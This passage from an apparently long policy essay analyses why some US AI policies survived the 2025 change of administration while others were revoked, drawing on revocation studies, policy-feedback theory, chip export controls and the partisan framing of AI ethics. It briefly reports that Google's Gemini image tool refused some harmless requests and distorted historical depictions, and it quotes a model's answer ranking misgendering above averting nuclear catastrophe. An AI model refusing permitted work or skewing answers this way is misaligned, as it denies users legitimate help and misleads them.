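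Her later paper, *Between Two Fires*, covers amendments as well as revocations, using 2,951 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them (32.9 per cent) and substantively amended 330 (11.2 per cent). Thrower followed each order year by year and jointly estimated the risks of revocation and amendment. In an average year, an order had about a 1.1 per cent chance of being revoked.

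Presidents were again less likely to revoke foreign-policy orders and orders that cited a recent statute, after allowing for other influences, but they amended both types more often. An amended order stays in force with different contents, so counting only revocations overstates how well these policies last. The orders are more likely than average to stay in force, but their contents may not last any longer than average.

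Thrower's finding about statutes is also too narrow to establish the legal-form explanation. She recorded whether an order cited a law passed within the preceding year, not whether Congress had written the order's policy into law. Both papers compare orders with other orders, so neither can show that a policy would last longer as a statute. Biden's AI order based its reporting duty for frontier models on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and Trump still revoked the order.

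Politics at the time had a larger effect. In the later paper, the odds of revocation were 86 per cent lower when the opposing party held Congress than when the president's party did. Thrower interprets this as a sign that presidents fear retaliation, such as hostile hearings or a law overturning the new order. Trump had Republican majorities in both chambers in January 2025, so he had little reason to fear such retaliation.

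Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, rechecked the data behind Thrower's first study and extended them to January 2021. They found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders whose revocations were credited to the wrong president. Correcting these errors did not change the results much, but adding or dropping control variables could make most of the political effects positive, negative or insignificant. A single order from 1986 also distorts the record. In it, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. These account for about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data.

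Lowande and Poznansky's most robust finding is unsurprising: presidents are more likely to revoke an order when they disagree with the president who signed it. The evidence that foreign-policy orders are revoked less often was weaker, because the difference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in their main model, though it became clearer without Franklin Roosevelt's orders.

### Outcomes that a revocation cannot undo

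Lowande and Poznansky's own explanation is outcome immutability, the degree to which revoking a policy leaves its existing effects in place. In 2015 Obama ordered local police to return some surplus military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. The Pentagon scrapped most of what came back. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but there was little left to hand out, and most police agencies were unwilling to pay for shipping again when another president might recall the equipment.

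To test the idea, they sorted nearly 6,500 orders into two groups. An order counted as immutable if it met any of three conditions:

- it released something the government could not get back, such as land or secret documents;
- it moved or physically altered property;
- it assigned property or staff to a specific purpose.

The researchers classified about 63 per cent of the orders by computer search for indicative phrases in the titles, and read and coded the rest themselves. In a trial on 200 orders, they coded separately and agreed 88.5 per cent of the time. They classed about 41 per cent of all orders as immutable.

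They report several effects, which can look inconsistent because they cover different periods and make different comparisons.

| Comparison | Period | Difference in revocation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable orders (30%) against immutable orders (21%) | Any time after signing | 9 points |
| The same, allowing for politics and other influences | Next presidential term | 6.6 points |
| Next president from the opposing party against the same party | Next presidential term | 4.5 points |
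| Order signed under unified against divided government | Next presidential term | 3 points |

The first row includes every revocation, even the routine clearing of orders decades old. The other rows cover only the following term. Presidents revoked about 11 per cent of orders in that term on average, so 6.6 points is a large difference. There is weaker evidence that immutable outcomes protect an order specifically from a hostile successor. A change of party seemed to matter mainly for mutable orders, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

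The theory does not predict that security policies as a class will last longer. Lowande and Poznansky coded 27 per cent of defence orders and 14 per cent of foreign-trade orders as immutable, compared with 41 per cent of civil-rights orders, a category that also includes privacy and access to government records. Some of the coding is debatable. Orders with titles about imposing sanctions count as immutable, although a president can lift sanctions, while those with titles about continuing export-control regulations count as mutable.

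The idea is more useful for single decisions about chips. No later president can recall a chip once a Chinese company has it, so allowing sales limits what a future ban can achieve. A president who blocks sales leaves his successor free to allow them. Restrictions are therefore easier to reverse than permissions, although the durability of the chip controls would suggest the opposite. Biden's guidance on civil rights was easy to reverse because most of it relied on agencies and companies to keep doing something, and they could stop when the guidance was withdrawn.

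### The rates applied to Biden's orders

These figures give a rough forecast for Order 14110. The average risk of revocation in the next term is 11 per cent. Trump came from the opposing party, which adds about 4.5 points. Biden signed the order in October 2023, when Republicans controlled the House, and divided government subtracts about 3 points. That puts the order's risk of revocation at 12 or 13 per cent.

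A security order that Biden signed in the same year would have had roughly the same risk of being revoked if a successor could undo its effects, as is true of most defence orders. If its effects could not be undone, for instance because it sent troops abroad, the risk would have been about 6 per cent. These estimates are crude because they simply add statistical effects together, which the model does not do, but they are good enough to predict that either order would probably survive.

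Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* suggests that executive orders issued during conflict with Congress last longer because they are of higher quality and have broader agreement behind them. Order 14110 was issued during such a period but lasted less than fifteen months.

The forecast fails because historical revocation rates are a poor guide to 2025. Trump's 64 per cent in one year is about four times what those rates imply for a whole term under an opposing president. Some of the revocations were trivial, such as the six orders on his first-day list that settled who would run a department or office if its leaders left (Federal Register, 2025). But *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026) also counts more than 100 revoked directives from presidents across six decades, so Trump was revoking much more than Biden's last-minute administrative orders.

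Revocation is so common that the loss of Order 14110 needs little special explanation. The survival of a security order doesn't prove that anything protected it, because Trump had left 58 of Biden's orders, more than a third, in place after a year. Only a handful of Biden's orders were AI security measures, too few for a comparison of revocation rates to mean much.

Trump kept one of two Biden executive orders with nearly the same legal form and revoked the other within hours of taking office. He kept Order 14105, of August 2023, which restricted American investment in Chinese technology. He revoked Order 14115, of February 2024, which imposed sanctions on people who undermined peace in the West Bank. Both orders concerned foreign affairs and relied on emergency economic powers, and Biden signed both under divided government. Trump's disagreement with the West Bank policy can explain why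 he treated them differently, but their legal form cannot.

### Does a statute cause survival?

Even if policies backed by statutes last longer, the statutes may not be the reason. Congress is most likely to pass a law where the parties already agree, and a policy the parties agree on would probably survive without one. Thrower found that presidents revoke fewer orders that concern foreign policy or are based on statutes, and she gives a similar explanation, that the contents of these orders are less controversial.

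The Treasury issued rules limiting outbound investment under Biden's order in October 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left office. Trump announced a review of the programme but kept it running. Congress then wrote much of it into law as the COINS Act, part of the defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. By then the programme had survived for eleven months under Trump, who could have ended it without Congress. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* attributes the act's large majorities to a consensus between the parties. That consensus came before the statute and produced both the statute and the programme's earlier survival.

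The act's supporters still thought the legal form would matter later. *COINS Act* (2026), an article on the website Military.com, explains that Congress codified the programme so that different administrations could not repeal it "on a whim". Congress also authorised $150 million a year in funding for two years. Baker McKenzie compares this with the roughly $45 million operating budget of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States.

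The act's protection is limited because it gives officials wide latitude over how to carry it out, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write new rules, and the existing ones apply in the meantime. The Treasury must take public comments on the new rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. So the investment limits will be slower to change than the chip controls, although both rest on statutes.

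Agreement can produce a statute that outlasts the agreement. Policies that a president wanted to end show whether the statute itself helps keep a policy in place. The CHIPS Act is one such case. Another is the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, which is a security law but not an AI measure. Congress passed it by wide margins and the Supreme Court upheld it. Rudalevige nonetheless lists five orders in which Trump dealt with its enforcement, and Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the ban while his officials arranged a sale.

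| Measure | Legal basis in January 2025 | Trump's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-rights tasks in Order 14110 | Executive order | Opposed | Revoked on his first day |
| West Bank sanctions | Executive order under emergency powers | Opposed | Revoked on his first day |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Executive order under emergency powers | Willing to keep | Kept, then codified |
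| Subsidies for chip factories | CHIPS Act, 2022 | Asked Congress to repeal it | Law intact, some terms changed |
| TikTok sale-or-ban law | Statute, 2024 | Opposed to a ban | Law intact, ban not enforced in 2025 |

When Trump opposed a policy, its legal form affected whether it formally survived. He revoked the orders within a day, while the statutes stayed on the books. Being in a statute protected a policy less in practice, because a president controls the officials who spend the money and enforce the law. The older statutes against discrimination in hiring, housing and lending also remain in force, and they provide a test of this for rights-based policies.

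Legal form hardly mattered when Trump was content with a policy. He kept the investment limits as an executive order, just as three presidents had kept export controls going without a standing statute. Legal form explains well how Trump could end Biden's civil-rights programme in a day, but it does not explain why he wanted to, or why he did not want to end the investment order, which he could have revoked just as easily.

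Trump's own policies can be reversed in the same way. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 executive orders that Trump issued between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, more than Obama or George W. Bush signed in two full terms. A Democrat who took office in 2029 could revoke any of them without Congress, including Order 14179 on American dominance in AI, and could also replace NSPM-11, the memorandum on military and intelligence uses. If that president revoked Order 14179 but kept NSPM-11, legal form could not explain the choice, because the two are equally easy to revoke.

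## The explanation from constituencies and policy feedback

According to this explanation, security measures lasted because they had a constituency, meaning an organised group inside or outside government that gains from a policy and will defend it. Cancelling the Pentagon's AI programmes would take money from the companies that supply them and work from the officers who run them. Rights-based measures had few such defenders, and Trump had no political debt to them. Withdrawing guidance on biased tenant screening, for example, would not take a contract away from anyone.

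This explanation draws on the theory of policy feedback, which holds that a policy, once in force, changes the politics that decide its future. The theory might show which policies a president would find politically difficult to revoke, even when their legal form allows it.

### How a policy creates its own defenders

Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War are a standard example of policy feedback. As Congress made them more generous, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby for better pensions. The Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies and pressed for expansion from inside the government.

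A policy can win defenders by paying people, by enlarging an agency, or by prompting investments that lose their value if the policy ends. It can also change how people behave as citizens. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites Andrea Campbell's finding that Social Security helped turn retired people into the most politically active age group in the United States.

These defenders matter most when a government wants to make cuts. *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson, 1996) studied attempts to shrink social programmes in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, and found the programmes far more durable than existing theories implied. A cut imposes a definite loss on an identifiable group, while taxpayers each gain a little at some uncertain point. People also fight harder to avoid a loss than to win a gain, and groups such as the American Association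 of Retired Persons, which had 28 million members by the late 1980s, warn them when a loss is coming. Politicians who make cuts therefore try to avoid blame by disguising the cut, compensating the groups they most fear, or persuading the other party to share responsibility.

Social programmes have obvious beneficiaries, but reforms meant to benefit everyone a little, such as a simpler tax code, attract defenders less easily. In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik argues that these reforms last when they break up the old system and force businesses to adapt. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines reorganised, merged or went bankrupt, and those that remained had built their businesses around the new rules. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the lobbyists and the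 process for writing tax bills in place, and Congress gradually opened new loopholes.

### Why feedback often fails

Patashnik and Zelizer wrote their article partly to correct the impression that policies usually entrench themselves. One common reason policies fail to do so is that they give each beneficiary too little. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, its sponsors extended eligibility to 227 congressional districts without adding money. No district gained enough to fight for the programme, and it disappeared within a few years.

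Delayed benefits can also weaken support for a policy. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937, but the original law put off monthly benefits until 1942. Congress brought the date forward to 1940 and raised the benefits, partly because a rival programme that paid immediately was winning more support. Policies can also fail when the agencies running them are weak. Patashnik and Zelizer contrast the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which successfully challenged racial discrimination by employers, with the housing department, which had less autonomy and failed to break up residential segregation around 1970.

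Hostile politics can defeat even a well-designed policy. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to face repeal, and that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. He cited research that put the annual risk during that decade at about 1 per cent for termination, and 4 or 5 per cent for either termination or major change. Those rates come from programmes with budgets, so they are weak evidence about how long an executive order will last. Patashnik also considers organised groups a better guide to a law's survival than opinion polls taken when it passes. That would help explain why broad public support for rules on AI did not protect Biden's order.

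Feedback can also weaken a policy by mobilising people against it. This may happen when the policy imposes unexpected losses on an organised group, politicians exploit voters' fear of losses, or a more attractive alternative appears. In 1988 Congress added prescription-drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged richer recipients up to $800 more a year. Opponents falsely claimed that every recipient would pay the full $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer recipients who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

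### Who would defend military AI

The Defense Department dominates federal spending on AI. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Its latest batch, from September 2023 to March 2026, contains 1,743 contracts, 1,319 of them from the Defense Department.

| Contracts dated | Potential value of defence AI contracts | Share of all federal AI contracts by potential value |
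|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $269 million | 76% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $4.3 billion | 95% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $90.7 billion | 98.9% |

Potential value is the most a contract could pay. Across all agencies, the government had committed only $7.2 billion of a possible $91.8 billion in the latest batch. The batches also cover periods of different lengths, and Biden was president for about half of the latest one, so the table does not show how much of the growth came under Trump. But it suggests that a supplier could expect to lose much more from a cut in military AI than from a cut anywhere else. The health department was a distant second in number of contracts, and its AI contracts had a potential value of $138 million.

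Small firms near military bases held many of the early contracts. Larger companies such as Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture's federal division then entered the market, and Denford and colleagues found that large vendors now dominate it by value. Still, 87 per cent of suppliers hold only one or two contracts. The constituency therefore includes a few companies that can afford a serious lobbying campaign and many small ones that can complain to their member of Congress.

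Cloud companies joined this constituency before the 2025 change of administration. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022. The developers of the best-known AI models followed in mid-2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Google's history looks like an example of policy feedback. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, after thousands of employees protested. Seven years later it was competing for military work. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. The Pentagon's growing demand for AI gave both companies a reason to change their positions, though probably not the only one.

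Headline budget figures should be read with care because officials and journalists use the label "AI" loosely. For example, the trade publication ExecutiveGov begins its list of the five biggest defence AI contracts of 2025 with a $20 billion cybersecurity agreement at the Treasury. According to *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026), the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones and only $200 million for AI and automation technologies as such. Drone makers would therefore have much more reason than software firms to defend the budget.

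Defence firms also spend far more on lobbying than AI developers. The eight largest American defence contractors spent $19.68 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Most of the contractors' lobbying presumably concerned aircraft, ships and missiles. Their relationships with the armed-services committees are much older than any AI policy, so policy feedback explains only part of their influence.

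Depending on a single customer can also weaken a constituency. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. Denford and colleagues write that this effectively ended its work across the federal government. Suppliers can defend a programme against a hostile president, but they are poorly placed to influence how the Pentagon runs it.

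### Who would defend the rights-based measures

The closest equivalents inside government were the civil-rights offices, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the housing department's fair-housing office. Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave such offices new work on AI but could not fund it, because only Congress can appropriate money. Most of their staff had been hired to enforce older laws and would still have that work if the AI tasks disappeared. Their leaders were also presidential appointees, so a new president could choose people who disliked the policy.

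Advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the privacy group EPIC had pressed for safeguards. They could criticise a revocation, and some could sue over particular uses of AI. But the order brought them no income and few new members, unlike the pensions that helped the Grand Army of the Republic recruit members. They also had little influence over Trump, whose supporters mostly did not belong to them.

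Hardly any company stood to lose money from the revocation. A few firms sell bias audits, and lasting federal rules would have brought them customers, but the industry was small and had other work. New York City, for example, has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Software vendors, landlords and employers were more likely to save money if the federal government required less of them.

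Voters had more at stake, but few could have known it. A pensioner notices immediately when a monthly payment shrinks, but an applicant whom a landlord rejects based on a screening program's recommendation may never learn that software was involved, let alone that a federal agency had issued guidance about it. Losing that guidance somewhat raises the risk of unfair treatment for millions of people.

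Pierson expected politicians to conceal cuts because the losers would be organised and angry, but Trump signed his first-day revocations on a stage in front of thousands of supporters. He had no need to avoid blame because the people who noticed the loss were mostly his opponents.

Biden's order also drew organised opposition before it had many beneficiaries. In July 2024, less than nine months after he signed it, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal it. The order might have been harder to repeal if it had led agencies to pay vendors to build safeguards into thousands of government systems, because those vendors would have had contracts to protect. Biden's memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, was a step in that direction, but it applied only to contracts that agencies put out for bids from late March 2025, two months after he left office.

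### How long each policy had to take root

The security measures were generally older, which gave them more time to gain defenders. But a policy can be signed months before anyone has to obey it, so it is better to measure that time from when its main duties began than from when it was signed.

| Measure | In force from | Time before Trump's return | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central Pentagon office for AI | June 2018 | More than six years | Kept |
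| Broad chip controls on China | October 2022 | Two years and three months | Largely kept |
| Order 14110 | October 2023 | Less than 15 months | Revoked |
| Minimum safeguards for agencies' own AI | December 2024 | Seven weeks | Rewritten |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | January 2025 | 18 days | Kept, then codified |

The top four rows fit the theory well. Agencies had only seven weeks' experience with the full safeguards in M-24-10, so few officials had built their work around them and few members of the public could have noticed a benefit.

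The investment limits are a serious exception. They imposed costs on American investors and paid nobody outside government, and only a small Treasury office ran them. They should have been easy to drop by every test in the feedback literature.

### The chief AI officers

Biden did create one constituency that outlasted his administration. He required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and in 2024 he set up a council to coordinate them. The officers had a rank and a place in the budget, and Trump's administration kept both the posts and the council.

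But their job changed. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes Biden's approach as adoption led by governance, in which officials first put inventories, reviews and safeguards in place. It describes Trump's as governance led by adoption, in which safeguards remain but officials judge success mainly by how much AI their agencies use.

The Brookings analysis supports this by comparing the two councils. It reports that 89 per cent of Trump's council members came from jobs in government, compared with 19 per cent of Biden's. It concludes that Biden's council was better suited to generating ideas and Trump's to applying AI inside agencies.

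The comparison is much weaker than the gap suggests. Denford and colleagues listed 17 members for Biden and only 9 for Trump, so 89 per cent means eight people. More seriously, they coded Biden's members by their last job before joining the council, but Trump's by their current job. Anyone who sits on a council of federal officials currently works for the government, so this method could produce a large gap even if the two groups had identical careers. The lists also include both administrations' secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, who are not typical AI officers.

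The memoranda and orders are better evidence for the shift in purpose. They suggest that an office can outlast the policy it was created to serve, because officials can keep their posts by adopting a new president's priorities. Chief AI officers had reason to defend their jobs, but not necessarily the safeguards.

### Nvidia against the chip controls

If concentrated interests decided the outcome, the chip controls should have been vulnerable to reversal. Their benefit, a slower Chinese military build-up, is spread across the American public and hard to see. Much of the cost falls on Nvidia, which sells the restricted chips and is the richest company in the dispute.

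Nvidia was slow to build a lobbying operation but then expanded it quickly. It spent $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. NVIDIA (2026) reported spending another $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026. The subjects listed in its filing include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the export regulations. The company's five lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the National Security Council, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Two of the five had worked in Trump's first administration, and two had worked for Democrats in Congress.

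In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported a much larger figure. It said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Part of the money went through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a board member. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of that total in public disclosures. The disclosed spending alone shows a serious campaign, but the full cost is uncertain.

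The money was modest by technology industry standards. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia spent $1.25 million. Access may have mattered more than money. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Nvidia won some important fights. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) treated the removal of the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill as a major victory for the company. A month later, Trump's rule allowed some sales of H200-class chips to China. Yet the best chips remained barred, and in the same month a committee voted by a wide margin for the AI OVERWATCH Act. Export controls were less stable than security policies are supposed to be, but they avoided the collapse that a simple account of lobbying would predict.

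The controls did have some commercial support. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before foreign ones, which would have helped any American company short of chips. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted that Anthropic lobbied on that bill and on export controls in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic has also publicly favoured strict controls. A ban on sales to China also hurts Chinese companies that compete with American AI developers. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent more on lobbying than Nvidia, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides chips.

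Nvidia's success also provoked opposition. In November 2026 Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing hostility to the company in both parties and said many Republicans were signalling support for tighter controls. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) wrote for the conservative American Enterprise Institute that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. This kind of feedback undermines the looser policy, because each sale Nvidia obtained gave its critics a new reason to ask Congress for a ban.

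The export controls also did not turn Nvidia into a supporter, whereas deregulation eventually won over the airlines that survived it. Nvidia grew enormously without much access to China, so it had the means to keep opposing the controls. It also had a reason to, because a later president could still restore that access.

### Are career officials protecting the controls?

Permanent staff can be a constituency too. In the 1940s, when Social Security still had few recipients, its administrators did much of the work of defending it. Some of Trump's supporters say that officials at BIS have done the same for Biden's chip policy.

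In his last week in office, Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences. Trump rescinded it in May 2025, but more than a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security had not published a replacement. Writing in RealClearMarkets, John Wagner, who held appointed posts in the veterans' and health departments, blames career staff left over from the Biden administration. He says they stalled the new rule and let licence applications pile up, so that a version of Biden's policy continued in practice. He also accuses Anthropic of hiring former Biden officials who helped design that policy.

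Critics of Trump's chip policy blame his appointees instead. *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, holds the department under Lutnick responsible for failures over smuggled chips. This addresses a different complaint from Wagner's, but it points to a difficulty for his argument. Political appointees run the Commerce Department and BIS, and they can order staff to draft a rule. BIS published a rule allowing H200-class sales in January 2026, after Trump decided he wanted one.

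Wagner's article names no official who disobeyed an instruction, and it says that Lutnick had already begun replacing people in 2025. A rule could equally be missing because Trump's own advisers disagreed about what should be in it. The accusation about licences is more plausible, because staff review applications one by one and a slow review can have the same effect as a refusal. But reviews can also be slow because there are too few staff or because staff are cautious about smuggling.

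Wagner says career officials at the Pentagon are also delaying the use of AI in weapons. If he is right about both departments, officials protect the routines they know, whether or not those routines serve national security. That would help explain why chip controls lasted, but it would be evidence against the idea that Pentagon staff are a dependable constituency for military AI.

### Prediction or description?

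Feedback theorists admit they are better at explaining why policies survive than at predicting whether they will. Patashnik and Zelizer write that scholars know what feedback can do but know much less about when it will happen. They quote Andrea Campbell's warning that researchers have tended to choose cases where feedback had already appeared. Anyone who starts with a policy that lasted can usually find a group that benefited from it.

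A fairer test is what someone could have forecast in January 2025 from a list of the organised groups that gained or lost from each policy, without considering China, legal form or party.

| Measure | Organised interests in January 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI programmes | Contractors and officers gain | Survives | Survived and grew |
| Subsidies for chip factories | Chipmakers and host states gain | Survives | Law intact, some terms changed |
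| Chief AI officers | The officers gain | Survives | Kept, with a new emphasis |
| Civil-rights tasks in Order 14110 | Few gain; companies save if it ends | Falls | Revoked |
| Chip controls on China | Nvidia loses heavily; few firms gain | Falls or weakens | Largely kept, with some loosening |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Investors lose; almost nobody gains | Falls | Kept, then codified |

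The forecasts are right for the first four measures, partly wrong for the chip controls and plainly wrong for the investment limits. Both failures concern policies aimed at China, where the rivalry explanation does better. Because this table was drawn up after the outcomes were known, even its correct forecasts are weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance would be.

Congressional hawks wanted the investment limits before the programme existed, and they gained no money or office from it, so they are not a constituency in the theory's usual sense. The theory could cover them if a constituency included everyone who likes a policy, but it would then amount only to the claim that policies with supporters tend to last.

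The persistence of military AI policy is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because neither Trump nor Biden tried to cut military AI spending. Contractors never had to resist a president who wanted cuts, so their power to do so is an inference from their contracts and the history of other defence programmes. The same firms may also have had enough influence to get the spending started, in which case the policy did not create their power.

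The investment limits may provide a better test later. Congress has since authorised enough money for the programme to pay for a sizeable staff, and companies are hiring lawyers and setting up checks to comply with it. If a future president who no longer cared about Chinese technology tried to end the programme, resistance from those officials and firms would be an example of policy feedback.

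## The explanation from the partisan meaning of AI ethics

Trump kept Biden's limits on investment in Chinese technology even though almost nobody outside government gained from them. One possible reason is that neither party had turned the limits into a partisan symbol. AI ethics had become one by January 2025, so a Republican president could please his supporters by revoking a policy on algorithmic bias, whether or not the revocation changed anything.

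Partisan coding happens when a policy comes to signal membership of one party, separately from its practical effects. It usually starts with politicians and commentators, who link an unfamiliar policy to a dispute people already care about. Few voters have an opinion on impact assessments for software, but many have strong ones on race and free speech. Once the policy stands for one side of that dispute, politicians on the other side can show loyalty by repealing it, and they risk looking disloyal if they want to keep part of it.

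For AI, the existing dispute was partly about social media. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) note that Republican leaders had already attacked the platforms' moderation as politically biased and a threat to free speech. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore expected Republicans to oppose AI safeguards justified by fairness but to accept those justified by safety.

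The association of AI ethics with Democrats could explain why Republicans lost interest in the 2021 commission's argument that protecting civil rights would help the United States compete with China. If this explanation is right, two safeguards that impose similar duties will fare differently when only one uses the language of equity.

### How AI ethics became a party issue

In October 2022 the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or their access to services. The Blueprint called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of a human decision-maker. It was non-binding advice. Only one of the five principles was mainly about discrimination, and its list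 of protected traits included religion, age and veteran status as well as race, sex and gender identity.

But Biden's officials presented the whole document as part of his work on equity. Its first note cites the racial-equity order he signed on his first day in office. Under its principle on discrimination, developers should carry out "equity assessments" and keep testing for disparities. Susan Rice, his domestic policy adviser, said the new measures delivered on his promise to "advance equity and economic opportunity", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022). Daniel Castro of ITIF, a think tank often aligned with industry, credits Trump's first administration with starting the national AI strategy and sees a key difference under Biden in the focus on bias, surveillance and civil rights.

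The issue reached a much wider public in February 2024, when users found that the image generator Google had recently added to its Gemini chatbot drew historical figures as the wrong race. On 22 February Google stopped the tool from generating pictures of people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", a hostile term for progressive views on race and gender. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as often downplaying or even ignoring white people.

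The next day, Google executive Raghavan (2024) blamed the failure on two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to exclude requests for which a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan mentioned no government rule, and Biden's order on AI did not tell companies whom to depict. But the pictures gave critics a vivid example of fairness work going wrong, which anyone could understand without knowing how the software worked.

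Republican officials had doubts about bias rules before this happened. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans supported bias audits for hiring software significantly less than Democrats did, and the gap did not change significantly between the two years. They also supported AI regulation in general less, by nearly the same margin, and were less supportive of taxes on companies' use of robots. Their view of bias audits may therefore have reflected a general dislike of regulation.

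In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The pledge appeared in the chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space travel. It was not one of the platform's twenty headline promises, although one of those was to cut federal funding for schools that pushed critical race theory. Defense One (2024) noted that the order had by then led to guidance on agencies' high-risk uses of AI and a final rule on discrimination by AI in health programmes.

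Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden "quickly politicized this issue" by claiming so much authority in a 110-page order when he should have worked with Congress. An executive order does become associated with one president in a way that a bipartisan law does not. But Trump signed two AI orders in his first term without turning AI into a partisan issue, so Biden's use of an executive order cannot fully explain why it became one.

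### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump extended the dispute to government purchasing. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he calls diversity, equity and inclusion an "existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples. One model, which he does not name but whose description fits Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

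Trump told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

The budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, which had to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. New contracts after the guidance had to require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency ended the contract because the supplier had broken these terms and failed to fix the problem. Suppliers can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer gives it.

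Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but the order still adds paperwork and financial risk for companies that sell to the government. His definition of diversity, equity and inclusion covers discrimination by race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Both supporters and opponents could now treat a technical purchasing rule as a statement about race.

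### Political views in code, or quality control?

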